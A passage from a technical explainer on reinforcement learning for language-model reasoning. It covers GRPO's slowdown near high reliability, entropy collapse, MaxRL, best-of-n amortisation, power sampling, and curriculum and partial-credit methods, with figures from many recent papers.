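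Measurements from training logs are higher. In a GRPO run on MATH with groups of 8, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found no variation in the marks in 58.8% of 16,882 steps. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it. A rise can be a good sign, since tasks that the model has mastered produce groups in which every response is right, but it also means that a growing share of the computing goes to responses the model can't learn from.

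Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and found that 69% of groups of four responses were all right or all wrong. They also proved that tasks of unequal difficulty always produce more of these unanimous groups than the average success rate suggests. Their remedy is to give every right response +1 and every wrong one −1 without subtracting the group mean, so that an all-wrong group still pushes the model away from what it tried. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 28.4% to 73.8% over seven training runs. However, the comparison used groups of only four, where the problem is worst, and the gain on MATH500 was too uncertain to confirm the result.

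### What each nine costs

In the toy model, when p is near 1, the failure rate f = 1 − p falls at a rate of about f², so f is approximately 1/t after t units of training. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate, such as from 1% to 0.1%, therefore takes about ten times as much training as the one before.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the updates larger when the success rate p is near 0 or 1. In very large groups, the score changes at a rate of √(p(1 − p)) instead of p(1 − p), the failure rate falls as 4/t², and each additional nine of reliability takes about 3.2 (√10) times as much training as the one before. Real groups are small, though, and this benefit disappears once a typical group no longer contains a failure, which happens at a success rate of about 96% for a group of 16.

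| Improvement in success rate | No normalisation | GRPO, very large groups | GRPO, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 90% | 13 | 5 | 6 |
| 90% to 99% | 95 | 14 | 27 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 905 | 43 | 236 |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 9,005 | 137 | 2,327 |

The units are arbitrary and developers would choose a different learning rate for each method, so the useful comparison is down each column. With groups of 16, the third nine takes almost nine times as long as the second, and the fourth takes ten times as long as the third. Normalisation still speeds up training by a constant factor of about four, but the time again grows about tenfold with each nine.

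The toy model is symmetric, so without normalisation, raising a task's success rate from 0.1% to 50% takes as long as raising it from 50% to 99.9%.

The 1/t rate also applies when there is more than one score. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that, for learning rates up to 1, the shortfall from the best possible reward after t updates eventually stays above Δ²/(6t), where Δ is the reward gap between the best action and the next best. Here Δ is 1, so the failure rate eventually stays above 1/(6t). The start can be even slower than in the toy model when a task consists of many successive choices. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) describes problems where this kind of training takes exponentially long because the best action starts with a probability close to zero.

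The lower bound assumes a fixed learning rate. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) shows that a suitable learning rate, adjusted during training, makes the shortfall shrink by a constant factor per update. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, would then take the same number of updates. But this result is for exact gradients, and in practice gradients are estimated from samples. At a success rate of 99.9%, the model fails on average once in 1,000 attempts, and adjusting the learning rate cannot help it learn from failures that were never sampled.

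### What the toy model leaves out

Some training recipes avoid updates on unanimous groups. *DAPO* (2025) introduced *dynamic sampling*, which keeps only groups that contain both right and wrong responses. In the toy model at high success rates, a kept group of 16 almost always contains exactly one failure, so nearly every update moves the score by the same amount and each additional nine takes about ten updates. But the model must generate about 7 groups per usable one at a success rate of 99%, 63 at 99.9%, and 625 at 99.99%, so each additional nine still takes about ten times as many attempts. Dynamic sampling still saves computation, because the model isn't updated on the discarded responses.

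Bay and Yearick tested the main GRPO variants on what amounts to 6,000 copies of the toy model, each with its own score and a starting success rate drawn from Big-Math. After 150 steps with groups of 8, the quarter of tasks that started out hardest had a mean success rate of 99% with GRPO and 88% without dividing by the standard deviation. Dynamic sampling was the fastest, but it needed 3.5 times as many samples.

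Other methods choose tasks by difficulty, which *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proposes as a way to escape sparse rewards. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) combines dynamic sampling with extra weight on the rare correct answers to hard tasks.

Real optimisers also rescale the update to each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients. For a single task, this would offset much of the slowdown, as long as some groups still contain a failure. In a real run, thousands of tasks share those parameters, and the tasks with large gradients set the scale, so a nearly mastered task contributes very little to each step. Ge and Liang (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, treat the division by the standard deviation as another adaptive step size. They found no statistically significant difference between normalisation schemes in their experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, which is a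 reason not to take the 3.2 and the 10 as predictions for a real run.

The toy model's biggest omission is that tasks share parameters. This sharing often helps. Yue and colleagues' GRPO run, for instance, also raised pass@1 on held-out problems. Practice on easier tasks may therefore raise the success rate on a task stuck at 0.1%, which can't happen in the toy model. But sharing can also do harm. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) found that learning to solve some training problems lowered the probability of correct solutions to others.

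### Mroueh's analysis

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, analysed the version of GRPO that includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, and got a more optimistic result. Instead of small gradient steps, he assumed that each round of training finds the best possible policy for that round's advantages, with the penalty included. He also ignored clipping. In terms of the score s used above, his result says that after round n

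s_n = s_start + 1 / (β√(p(1 − p))),

where p is the success rate after the previous round and β is the strength of the penalty. (The full formula has a small constant under the square root to avoid division by zero.) The added term is always positive, so if the success rate settles, it settles above where it started. With β = 5, a task that starts at 10% settles at about 16%.

This formula has no slowdown near the ends. With β = 0.1, the value in Mroueh's experiment, every task that starts above 0.1% would exceed 99.99% after a single round. That experiment trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for one epoch (one pass through the training data), and the average success rate on test questions rose from 21% to 37.5%. His analysis is therefore better read as describing where training would end up, given unlimited optimisation in each round, than how fast it gets there.

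In both the toy model and Mroueh's analysis, a success rate that starts at exactly 0 stays at 0. In his experiment, the success rate also barely improved on questions that the starting model never solved in 50 samples. This is weak confirmation, because he sampled the training responses at a temperature of 0.1, which makes rare responses even rarer.

### Why the answers become less varied

In Mroueh's ideal solution, every correct response to a question gains probability by the same factor, so training doesn't favour one way of solving a problem over another. Small gradient steps, however, favour the solution the model already gives more often. Suppose a model gives one correct solution, A, 20% of the time, another correct solution, B, 5% of the time, and a wrong answer 75% of the time. If each response has its own score, exact gradient ascent raises A's score four times as fast as B's at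 the start, because the model produces A four times as often. This makes A even more likely relative to B, which increases the ratio between their rates further.

| | Solution A | Solution B | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| Small gradient steps, until p = 99% | 97.1% | 1.9% | 1% |
| Mroueh's ideal solution, at p = 99% | 79.2% | 19.8% | 1% |

B is a good solution, but the model uses it less than it did before training. This doesn't lower the success rate on this task, but it may on another task that only B's method can solve, because the model uses the same parameters for both.

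At the token level, *CE-GPPO* (2025) derives the general rule that entropy falls when already probable tokens tend to have higher advantages. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that, conversely, rewarding improbable responses flattens the distribution. In practice the first case dominates. When Xu, Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026), entropy per token dropped from about 0.25 to almost zero, mostly in the first 50 steps. Updates that lowered entropy outweighed those that raised it throughout that period. *DAPO* raised the upper clipping limit, which lets improbable tokens gain more probability in one step, and Xu and colleagues found that the updates this limit cuts off would mostly have raised entropy. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*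 (2026) lists other proposed causes of falling entropy, including the model's architecture, and adds the build-up of random error over a long run.

A model can also lose its variety before reinforcement learning starts. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter coding model on written solutions for between 1 and 5.8 epochs, then gave each version the same GRPO training. Before GRPO, the version with the most fine-tuning had a higher pass@1 than the one with the least (18.7% against 15.1%) but little more than half the entropy. During GRPO, its pass@10 peaked at only 48.1%, against 80.6% for the version with the least fine-tuning. Aphale and Liu attribute this to the low-entropy model writing nearly the same response eight times, so that all eight get the same mark. When the success rate is below 8.3%,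 more than half of groups of eight contain no success, and in one run the most fine-tuned version's success rate fell to 2%.

The gap between 80.6% and 48.1% probably overstates the effect, since those are peaks measured with 20 samples per problem on 40 problems. With 128 samples per problem after training, the two versions scored 59.7% and 55.3%, both below their scores before GRPO. A larger model that started with success rates of 35% to 41% showed no such reversal.

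Low entropy isn't always harmful. It can mean that the model makes fewer mistakes, varies its wording less, or has dropped useful strategies. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) uses the term "harmful collapse" only for a loss of strategies that comes with lower coverage at large k or worse results on unfamiliar problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practitioners' notes, describes runs where low entropy accompanied productive sharpening. It also reports that limiting updates on the tokens most responsible for the fall in entropy slowed the collapse but did not always prevent it.

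### Remedies, measured by pass@k

The evidence for many of the proposed remedies covers only average accuracy. One example is the method by Xu and colleagues, which rebalances the updates that raise and lower entropy.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, measured pass@k up to k = 256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on MATH for 20 epochs with groups of eight attempts per problem. They argue that most of the training is wasted if the aim is coverage, because a task with one success in eight attempts already has an estimated pass@256 of almost 100%, and more training can hardly raise it. Between epochs 5 and 20, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

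They compared three remedies, each added to a baseline method that gives right responses less weight than wrong ones. The first stops training early, and the second skips tasks with at least six successes in eight attempts. The third, *Bayesian Boundary Gating* (BBG), estimates how much more training on each task could add to pass@k and skips the tasks where the estimate is negligible. BBG concentrates training on tasks with few or no successes. When every attempt at a task fails, training can only move the model away from the wrong responses it sampled.

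| Training | OlympiadBench: pass@1 | pass@256 | Minerva: pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 28.5 | 78.5 | 24.4 | 80.9 |
| Starting recipe, 20 epochs | 38.5 | 73.7 | 38.9 | 77.9 |
| Stopped after 5 epochs | 36.3 | 77.4 | 36.0 | 79.4 |
| Skipping tasks with 6 or more successes in 8 | 37.9 | 77.2 | 35.0 | 80.8 |
| BBG | 37.1 | 78.5 | 37.1 | 81.1 |

Stopping after five epochs lowered pass@1 by two or three points but recovered more than three-quarters of the lost coverage on OlympiadBench and half of it on Minerva. BBG recovered all of the lost coverage and lowered pass@1 by one or two points. Differences of a point are hard to interpret because Chen, Zheng and colleagues report the starting recipe twice, and its scores differ by up to a point between the two tables.

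On both benchmarks, BBG only brings pass@256 back to the base model's level. On AIME 2025 it raised pass@256 from 53.3% to 63.3%, or three more problems out of 30. These experiments cover a single training set and a 7-billion-parameter model, and Chen, Zheng and colleagues warn that the method may be a poor choice where accuracy on a single attempt matters most. That includes agents that have to get a task right the first time, because BBG skips updates on tasks the model already solves most of the time, and those updates are the ones that raise a success rate from, say, 90% to 99%.

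## Is reinforcement learning the same as best-of-n sampling built into the model?

A developer with a checker can raise a model's success rate without changing the model, by sampling n responses to each task and keeping one that passes. This is called *best-of-n* sampling, and every use requires generating n responses and running the checker. A model trained to produce what best-of-n would have kept needs only one response and no checker. Training a model this way is called *amortisation*, after the accounting term for spreading a one-off cost over many uses.

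Reinforcement learning can save more responses in use than it takes in training. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models for 1,000 steps on batches of 256 problems with 16 responses each, which is about 4.1 million responses. If such a run saved users 15 responses per question, it would make up for the responses used in training after about 273,000 questions.

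### The best-of-n policy

On a task with success rate p, best-of-n succeeds with probability

q = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

This is the formula for pass@k with n in place of k. Amortisation would turn the base model's pass@n into the trained model's pass@1.

If the procedure picks at random among the responses that pass, every correct response becomes more probable by the same factor, q/p, and every wrong one becomes less probable by a factor of (1 − q)/(1 − p). The odds between any two correct responses stay the same, as in Mroueh's ideal solution. Small gradient steps, however, favour the more common response.

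*KL divergence* measures how far the new policy has moved from the base model. It is the average logarithm of the ratio between a response's new and old probabilities, taken over the new policy's responses. Best-of-n uses only two ratios, so

KL = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

With p = 0.1 and n = 16, the success rate is 81.5%. Correct responses become 8.1 times as probable, and wrong ones about a fifth as probable. The KL divergence from the base model is 1.4 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm), and it approaches ln(1/p), or 2.3 nats for this task, as n grows. No other policy with the same success rate has a lower divergence.

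### The price in samples

| Success rate of one attempt | Samples for 90% | Samples for 99% | Samples for 99.9% | KL divergence at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22 | 44 | 66 | 2.2 nats |
| 0.01 | 230 | 459 | 688 | 4.5 nats |
| 0.001 | 2,302 | 4,603 | 6,905 | 6.8 nats |

With best-of-n sampling, each additional nine of reliability takes the same number of extra samples, about 22 when p is 0.1. In the one-task toy model of gradient training, each nine took about ten times as much training as the last, because the gradient shrinks and there are fewer failures to learn from. The policy doesn't have to move much further, since at p = 0.1, going from 99% to 99.9% raises the KL divergence only from 2.22 to 2.29 nats.

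The number of samples needed also rises tenfold with each tenfold cut in p. In theory, repeated rounds avoid this. Two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-16, and four rounds of best-of-16 would raise the success rate on a task from 0.1% to above 99%. But a model can't copy a success it hasn't sampled, and at a success rate of 0.1% the first success takes 1,000 attempts on average.

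### Training a model on its own best responses

Three methods from 2024, BOND, variational best-of-n and BoNBoN, trained models to imitate their own best-of-n output. They were designed mainly for scores from a model of human preferences, which rank responses instead of marking them right or wrong. If no two responses tie, best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n·u^(n−1), where u is the share of the model's responses that score lower. With n = 16, the best responses become 16 times as probable and the median response becomes about 2,000 times less probable. The KL divergence from the original model is then ln n − (n − 1)/n on any task, or 1.8 nats for n = 16.

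The methods approach this target in different ways. BOND estimates u from a few samples and repeats the process with a small n. Variational best-of-n minimises the KL divergence from the trained policy to the best-of-n distribution. BoNBoN trains the model to copy its best response and to prefer that response to its worst.

*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) describes training a model without a scorer, using the answers that its own samples most often agree on. This raised majority-vote accuracy by 2.4 to 3.3 points on four hard benchmarks. It also raised pass@32 by 10.0 points on AIME 2024 (three of 30 problems) and 16.7 points on AIME 2025 (five of 30). The paper argues that pure sharpening can't systematically produce correct answers where no sample was correct. But a model that misses a problem in all 32 samples may still have a 1% or 2% chance of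 solving it on each try, and raising that chance would also be sharpening.

### MaxRL changes the objective

Tajwar and colleagues' method, MaxRL (maximum likelihood reinforcement learning), maximises the average of log p instead of the average of p. The logarithm can be written as an infinite sum:

log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

Each (1 − p)^k is 1 minus pass@k, so raising log p means raising the sum of pass@1, half of pass@2, a third of pass@3, and so on. Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term of this sum. MaxRL with groups of N responses keeps the first N terms, so it rewards a weighted sum of pass@k scores rather than pass@k for a single k.

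MaxRL changes one line of GRPO, dividing by the group's mean reward instead of the standard deviation of the rewards. If two of eight responses are right, each right one gets an advantage of 3 and each wrong one −1, compared with 1.73 and −0.58 in GRPO. If seven are right, MaxRL gives 0.14 and −1, compared with 0.38 and −2.65.

Summing the N terms shows that MaxRL multiplies the ordinary gradient for a task by (1 − (1 − p)^N)/p. Best-of-N makes correct responses more probable by the same factor. This factor is large for hard tasks and close to 1 for easy ones, whereas GRPO gives extra weight to both.

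| Success rate | GRPO, very large groups | MaxRL, very large groups | MaxRL, groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.1 | 100 | 14.9 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 99% | 10.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

In the toy model with very large groups, raising a success rate from 0.1% to 50% takes 8 units of time with this weighting, compared with 1,013 without it. Going from 50% to 99.9% takes 1,005 units instead of 1,013. With groups of 16, going from 0.1% to 50% would take at least 63 units, because the weight can't exceed 16. MaxRL should therefore help a model solve more tasks, but do little to make it more reliable on tasks it already solves at least half the time.

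The experiments support the first half of that prediction. Tajwar and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested them on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight comparisons, MaxRL had a higher pass@k than both GRPO and the base model, and a pass@1 similar to or better than GRPO's. GRPO's models needed 2.3 to 19.2 times as many samples to reach the same coverage. A smaller test trained a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K for 50 epochs. GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 epochs and lost much of its coverage with further training. MaxRL improved more slowly at first, but it overtook GRPO at about epoch 30 and stayed above the base model's pass@k for much of the run.

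These results come from a workshop paper on small models, and the method works only with right-or-wrong rewards. Still, they suggest that much of the lost coverage comes from the choice of objective rather than from reinforcement learning itself. The paper doesn't test how quickly MaxRL raises a success rate from 99% to 99.9%.

### Sharpening without a checker

If reinforcement learning mainly concentrates probability on responses the base model already favours, the same effect might be possible without training or a checker. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by sampling from a *power distribution*, in which the probability of a complete response is proportional to its base-model probability raised to a power α. They found that α = 4 worked best.

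Sampling from the power distribution differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens probabilities one token at a time. Suppose a model gives response A with probability 40% and responses B and C with 30% each, and B and C begin with the same word. The power distribution with α = 4 raises A to 61%. Sampling at the matching temperature of 0.25 lowers A to 16%, because A's first word has a probability of 40% and the first word shared by B and C has 60%.

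Nobody can sample from the power distribution directly, because that would require adding up the probabilities of all possible responses. Karan and Du approximate it in blocks of 192 tokens. After each new block, their algorithm picks a random point in the text so far, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the rewrite based largely on its probability under the base model. It repeats this ten times per block, generating about 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

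In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) developed a faster approximation that writes 64 candidates in parallel and periodically replaces weak ones with copies of strong ones. They compared the methods on MATH500, using GRPO models that Karan and Du had trained on MATH.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 49.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 62.8% |
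| Most probable of 64 responses | 71.4% | 67.0% |
| Karan and Du's sampler | 74.8% | 70.6% |
| Power-SMC | 76.1% | 71.5% |
| GRPO | 78.0% | 74.0% |

Power sampling comes within two to four points of GRPO. Lowering the temperature alone closes more than half of GRPO's lead over ordinary sampling, so the more elaborate samplers add less than they first seem to. With 16 samples per problem, both power samplers solved about 98% of MATH500 using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the GRPO model levelled off near 90%. Power-SMC took only about 1.5 times as long as ordinary sampling because its 64 candidates run in parallel, but those candidates still require extra compute.

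Both papers also report that power sampling, which needs no further training, beats GRPO on HumanEval, but their baselines conflict. Before GRPO training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 32.9% in Karan and Du's tests and 64.0% in those of Azizi and colleagues. The second score is higher than the 56.1% that both papers list for the GRPO model, so power sampling's lead may come more from the test setup than from the sampler.

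On harder problems, power sampling does much worse. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave each method up to 8,192 tokens and used temperature 0.6 for ordinary sampling. For Qwen3-4B, power sampling raised the MATH500 score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.4%. On AIME 2024, ordinary sampling scored 10.0%, power sampling 9.6% and the trained model 23.1%. Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%.

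These samplers also may not reach the power distribution. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) found in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* that Power-SMC's 64 candidates shrank to the equivalent of about eight independent ones within 64 tokens. A simpler method, which keeps the most probable partial responses every 64 tokens and copies them, scored 70.0% on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-7B, against 70.6% for Power-SMC. They conclude that the gains come from selecting probable text, regardless of the method.

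They also trained models to match the power distribution directly. This training gave the best results of any method they tried on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (78.4% on MATH500), but it trailed Power-SMC on a smaller model. It failed on the untuned Qwen2.5-7B because the model collapsed into very short responses. A response's probability falls with every extra token, so a power distribution tends to favour short responses, while reinforcement learning on mathematics usually makes responses longer.

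Other papers find more value in careful sampling. *Explore Broadly, Reason Sharply* (2026) reports that, at the same token budget, several sampling chains that exchange drafts beat both best-of-n chosen by likelihood and longer refinement of a single chain, with the largest lead over the single chain on AIME. *Recipes for Steering and Scaling LLMs via Sampling* (2026) reports other samplers that use extra computing better than Karan and Du's, but still finds best-of-n a strong baseline. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a further gain of 2.8 to 6.6 points on MATH500 from adapting the exponent instead of fixing it at 4.

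All these methods depend on more probable responses being right more often. If a model gives a wrong response 60% of the time and the right one 40%, raising both probabilities to the fourth power and rescaling cuts the right one's share to 16%, whereas best-of-n with a checker would raise it. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) shows that power sampling can also make correct answers more common while narrowing their lead in a majority vote. For example, the right answer might rise from 30% to 35% of samples while the most common wrong one rises from 25% to 40%. In *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026) propose sharpening the distribution of final answers instead, which favors answers that many plausible lines of reasoning lead to.

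### Several tries inside one attempt

A model can also do best-of-n within a single response by working out an answer, checking it, and starting again if the check fails. If its checks were perfect, m independent tries would succeed as often as best-of-m with an outside checker.

Real checks miss errors. Suppose a model always recognises a right answer, catches a wrong one with probability c, and keeps trying until it accepts something. Its success rate is then

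p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

If a model succeeds on 10% of tries, catches 80% of its errors, and retries each time it catches one, its final answer is right 36% of the time, after an average of 3.6 tries. If it catches 99% of its errors, its final answer is right 92% of the time, after an average of 9.2 tries. Allowing more tries can't make up for a poor check, because the model stops at the first answer that passes, even if that answer is wrong.

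Chess gives a clear example of this amortisation. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to play chess and taught them to write out their reasoning before moving. For each training example, they sampled several continuations of a game, merged those that began with the same moves into a tree, and wrote out the branches one after another, followed by the best line. A single response therefore contains a small search. Reinforcement learning then steadily raised pass@1 on chess puzzles, while pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models.

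In mathematics, the model learns this habit during training. Zhang and colleagues found that their trained 4-billion-parameter model used "Wait" about 5.7 times per AIME response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. The trained model's responses were also twice as long, at 6,504 tokens against 3,248. Forcing the base model to write "Wait" at points where the trained model tended to use it didn't give it the same ability, and its score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. The trained model's advantage seems to come from when it checks its work and what it does next.

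Comparing models by the number of attempts therefore favors the one that writes longer responses. On 120 AIME problems, the trained model solved 19.8% with one attempt, about as many as the base model solved with four (20.8%). But the trained model's attempt used as many tokens as two base attempts, so it needed about half the tokens rather than a quarter. With 64 attempts, the trained model solved 51.9% of the problems. The base model solved 52.5% with 128 attempts, which used about the same number of tokens. With larger token budgets, the base model solved more problems.

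### Where the comparison fails

If training had turned a model into its own best-of-n policy, the trained model's pass@k would equal the base model's pass@(nk) for every k. This is because, on a task the base model solves with probability p per attempt, k attempts by the best-of-n policy all fail with probability (1 − p)^(nk), the same as nk attempts by the base model. We can test this on Zhang and colleagues' figures with n = 4, the value that fits the results for a single attempt.

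| Attempts by the trained model | Qwen3-4B: base, four times as many attempts | Qwen3-4B: trained | Qwen3-8B: base, four times as many attempts | Qwen3-8B: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.8% | 19.8% | 27.3% | 28.3% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 29.6% | 38.6% | 42.6% |
| 16 | 43.3% | 39.4% | 50.2% | 50.1% |
| 64 | 61.6% | 51.9% | 68.3% | 57.4% |

The rule works fairly well up to 16 attempts, but beyond that it is off by about ten points in both models. Some of the base model's gain beyond that point probably comes from lucky guesses. Even so, the trained models behave like best-of-4 only for a few attempts, and they fall far short of best-of-256. Yue and colleagues found a similar shortfall, with pass@1 after training more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

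A best-of-n policy would also keep the variety of the base model's correct responses. In 16 responses to an AIME problem, Zhang and colleagues' base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, while the trained model produced only 3.2, most of them variations on "Alright, I have this problem". The base model's correct responses may have been less varied than its wrong ones, but probably not by enough to explain this drop.

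That opening also shows that training can change habits that carry over to new problems, whereas best-of-n only improves the answer to the task at hand. Making the base model begin with "Alright" raised its AIME score from 10.0% to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from reinforcement learning. Replacing the base model's first-choice token with the trained model's wherever the two differed, at about 4% of positions, recovered 90.5% of the gain. Most of these tokens were ordinary words, not signs of reflection such as "Wait". The AIME problems weren't in the training set, so the model had learned ways of working and not just answers.

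The same sharing of parameters can make a model worse at some tasks. Best-of-n with a checker can't lower the success rate on any task, because it makes every wrong response less probable. Reinforcement learning can, and Shen and colleagues found that on hard chess puzzles it made some wrong moves more likely as well as some right ones. But in mathematics, the loss of coverage may be avoidable. Zhang and colleagues' hybrid of the base and trained models nearly matched the trained 4-billion-parameter model on a single attempt (19.0% against 19.8%). Within 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, against 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. However, the hybrid runs both models at every token, and its lead over the base model could still be due to chance.

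## When does reinforcement learning solve problems the base model could not?

If every response to a task fails, GRPO learns nothing from that task. When training does make such a task solvable, the first success usually comes with help from partial credit for incomplete solutions, practice on other tasks, or a few solutions written by a stronger model.

### Partial credit, then a sudden jump

*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest test. The team built DELTA, a collection of programming tasks that a program can generate in any number and check automatically. Its main puzzles come from *Manufactoria*, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. One kind of machine removes the color at the front of the tape and sends the robot down a path that depends on that color, and the other kind adds a color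 at the end. Sun and colleagues invented a text notation for these factories and wrote new puzzles, so that no model could have read the solutions during pretraining.

In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence of colors. Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 12,800 attempts, 128 on each of 100 HAS test puzzles, which puts its average success rate below about 0.023% with 95% confidence. After training on 742 other HAS puzzles, it solved essentially all of the test puzzles.

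GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward. When the reward was the share of tests passed, the score rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, with hardly any complete solutions. Partial credit alone may have been insufficient because a program that rejects every robot still passes each test where rejection is correct. Training succeeded when it started with partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of programs were complete solutions, and then the rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

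Sun and colleagues call this *grokking*, a term for small networks that memorise their training examples and suddenly generalise much later. The resemblance is loose, because here the score on the training puzzles also stayed near zero until the jump. In the one-task toy model of gradient training, the success rate also jumps suddenly, without any new strategy. As it rises from 0.1% to 50%, it stays below 1% for 89% of the time. Sharpening a very rare success would therefore also produce a sudden jump, so the evidence for widening is the long run of failures before training.

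Two tricks made the jump happen earlier. The first was to keep up to three recent successful solutions to each puzzle and add them to later groups of responses, although the model then took longer to converge. The second, combined with the first, was to show the model the tests it had failed and let it continue writing. This made training less stable, and the model often repeated its original wrong program.

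Practice on other puzzles could replace partial credit, but only if they were closely related to the target puzzles. Sun and colleagues trained the model on basic puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families of similar difficulty, then on HAS. The model nearly mastered HAS when the intermediate puzzles involved matching color patterns, but its success rate stayed low when they involved treating the tape as a number and comparing it with a threshold.

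On a harder family, PREPEND, partial credit rose a little and stalled, and the model never produced a complete solution.

In a second set of DELTA tasks, the model writes programs that simulate balls bouncing inside moving containers. The base model could already solve some of the easiest, so training used the all-or-nothing reward from the start, on 6,000 tasks for 300 steps. The success rate jumped again, to about 70% around step 200. The gains shrank as the test tasks got harder, from 50–75% on the next level to single digits two levels further up. The trained model's success rate stayed near zero on cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as starting positions that make the ball repeat its path exactly.

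### A few solutions from a stronger model

Most mathematics problems have no natural partial credit, since the checker sees only the final answer. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, had a teacher model supply the missing successes. A *curriculum* usually means moving from easy tasks to hard ones. Here it means choosing the training problems afresh in each of three rounds, according to what the model can currently do:

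1. The model attempts every training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers sort the problems by the number of attempts needed for a first success.
2. The teacher writes solutions to between 20 and 43 problems that took more than 32 attempts or stayed unsolved, and the model learns to reproduce them.
3. The model trains with ordinary GRPO on a range of difficulty that still includes enough problems it sometimes solves.

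The table shows pass@256 for five models, averaged over AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 65.1 | 66.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.6 | 48.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4 | 56.6 | 59.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.0 | 34.0 | 56.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 35.0 | 36.9 | 40.8 |

The curriculum raised coverage in all five models, by an average of 9.8 points. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by an average of 0.5 points, with a loss of 15 points in one model and a gain of 14 in another. The starting models left 538 problems unsolved, counting a problem once for each model that missed it. The curriculum-trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved.

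The size of these gains may be overstated. The pass@256 scores imply about 544 unsolved problems before training and 371 after, but the problem counts give 538 and 350. Reported pass@1 is inconsistent too, with the curriculum version of Qwen2.5-7B solving 63.9% of MATH500 on the first attempt in one table and 46.1% in another. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used as their judge, solves only 15.2% of MATH500 on the first attempt before training, which is suspiciously low. If the evaluation cut off its long responses or failed to recognize its answers, part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the length limit or to format an answer.

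Cai and colleagues compared the full method with ordinary RLVR but not with training on the teacher's solutions alone, so their results don't show how much the reinforcement learning added. Imitation also widened coverage in earlier experiments. Each model saw surprisingly few written solutions, between 60 and 103 in total.

### Long training on many kinds of task

The best-known claim that reinforcement learning widens the range of problems a model can solve comes from ProRL. Its developers argued that earlier training runs had been too short and had covered too few kinds of task. The same NVIDIA group followed it with *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), in which they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 tasks: 40,000 in mathematics, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 in science, 24,000 in code and 10,000 in following instructions. The model could earn partial credit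 on code, puzzles and instructions. Training took about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs.

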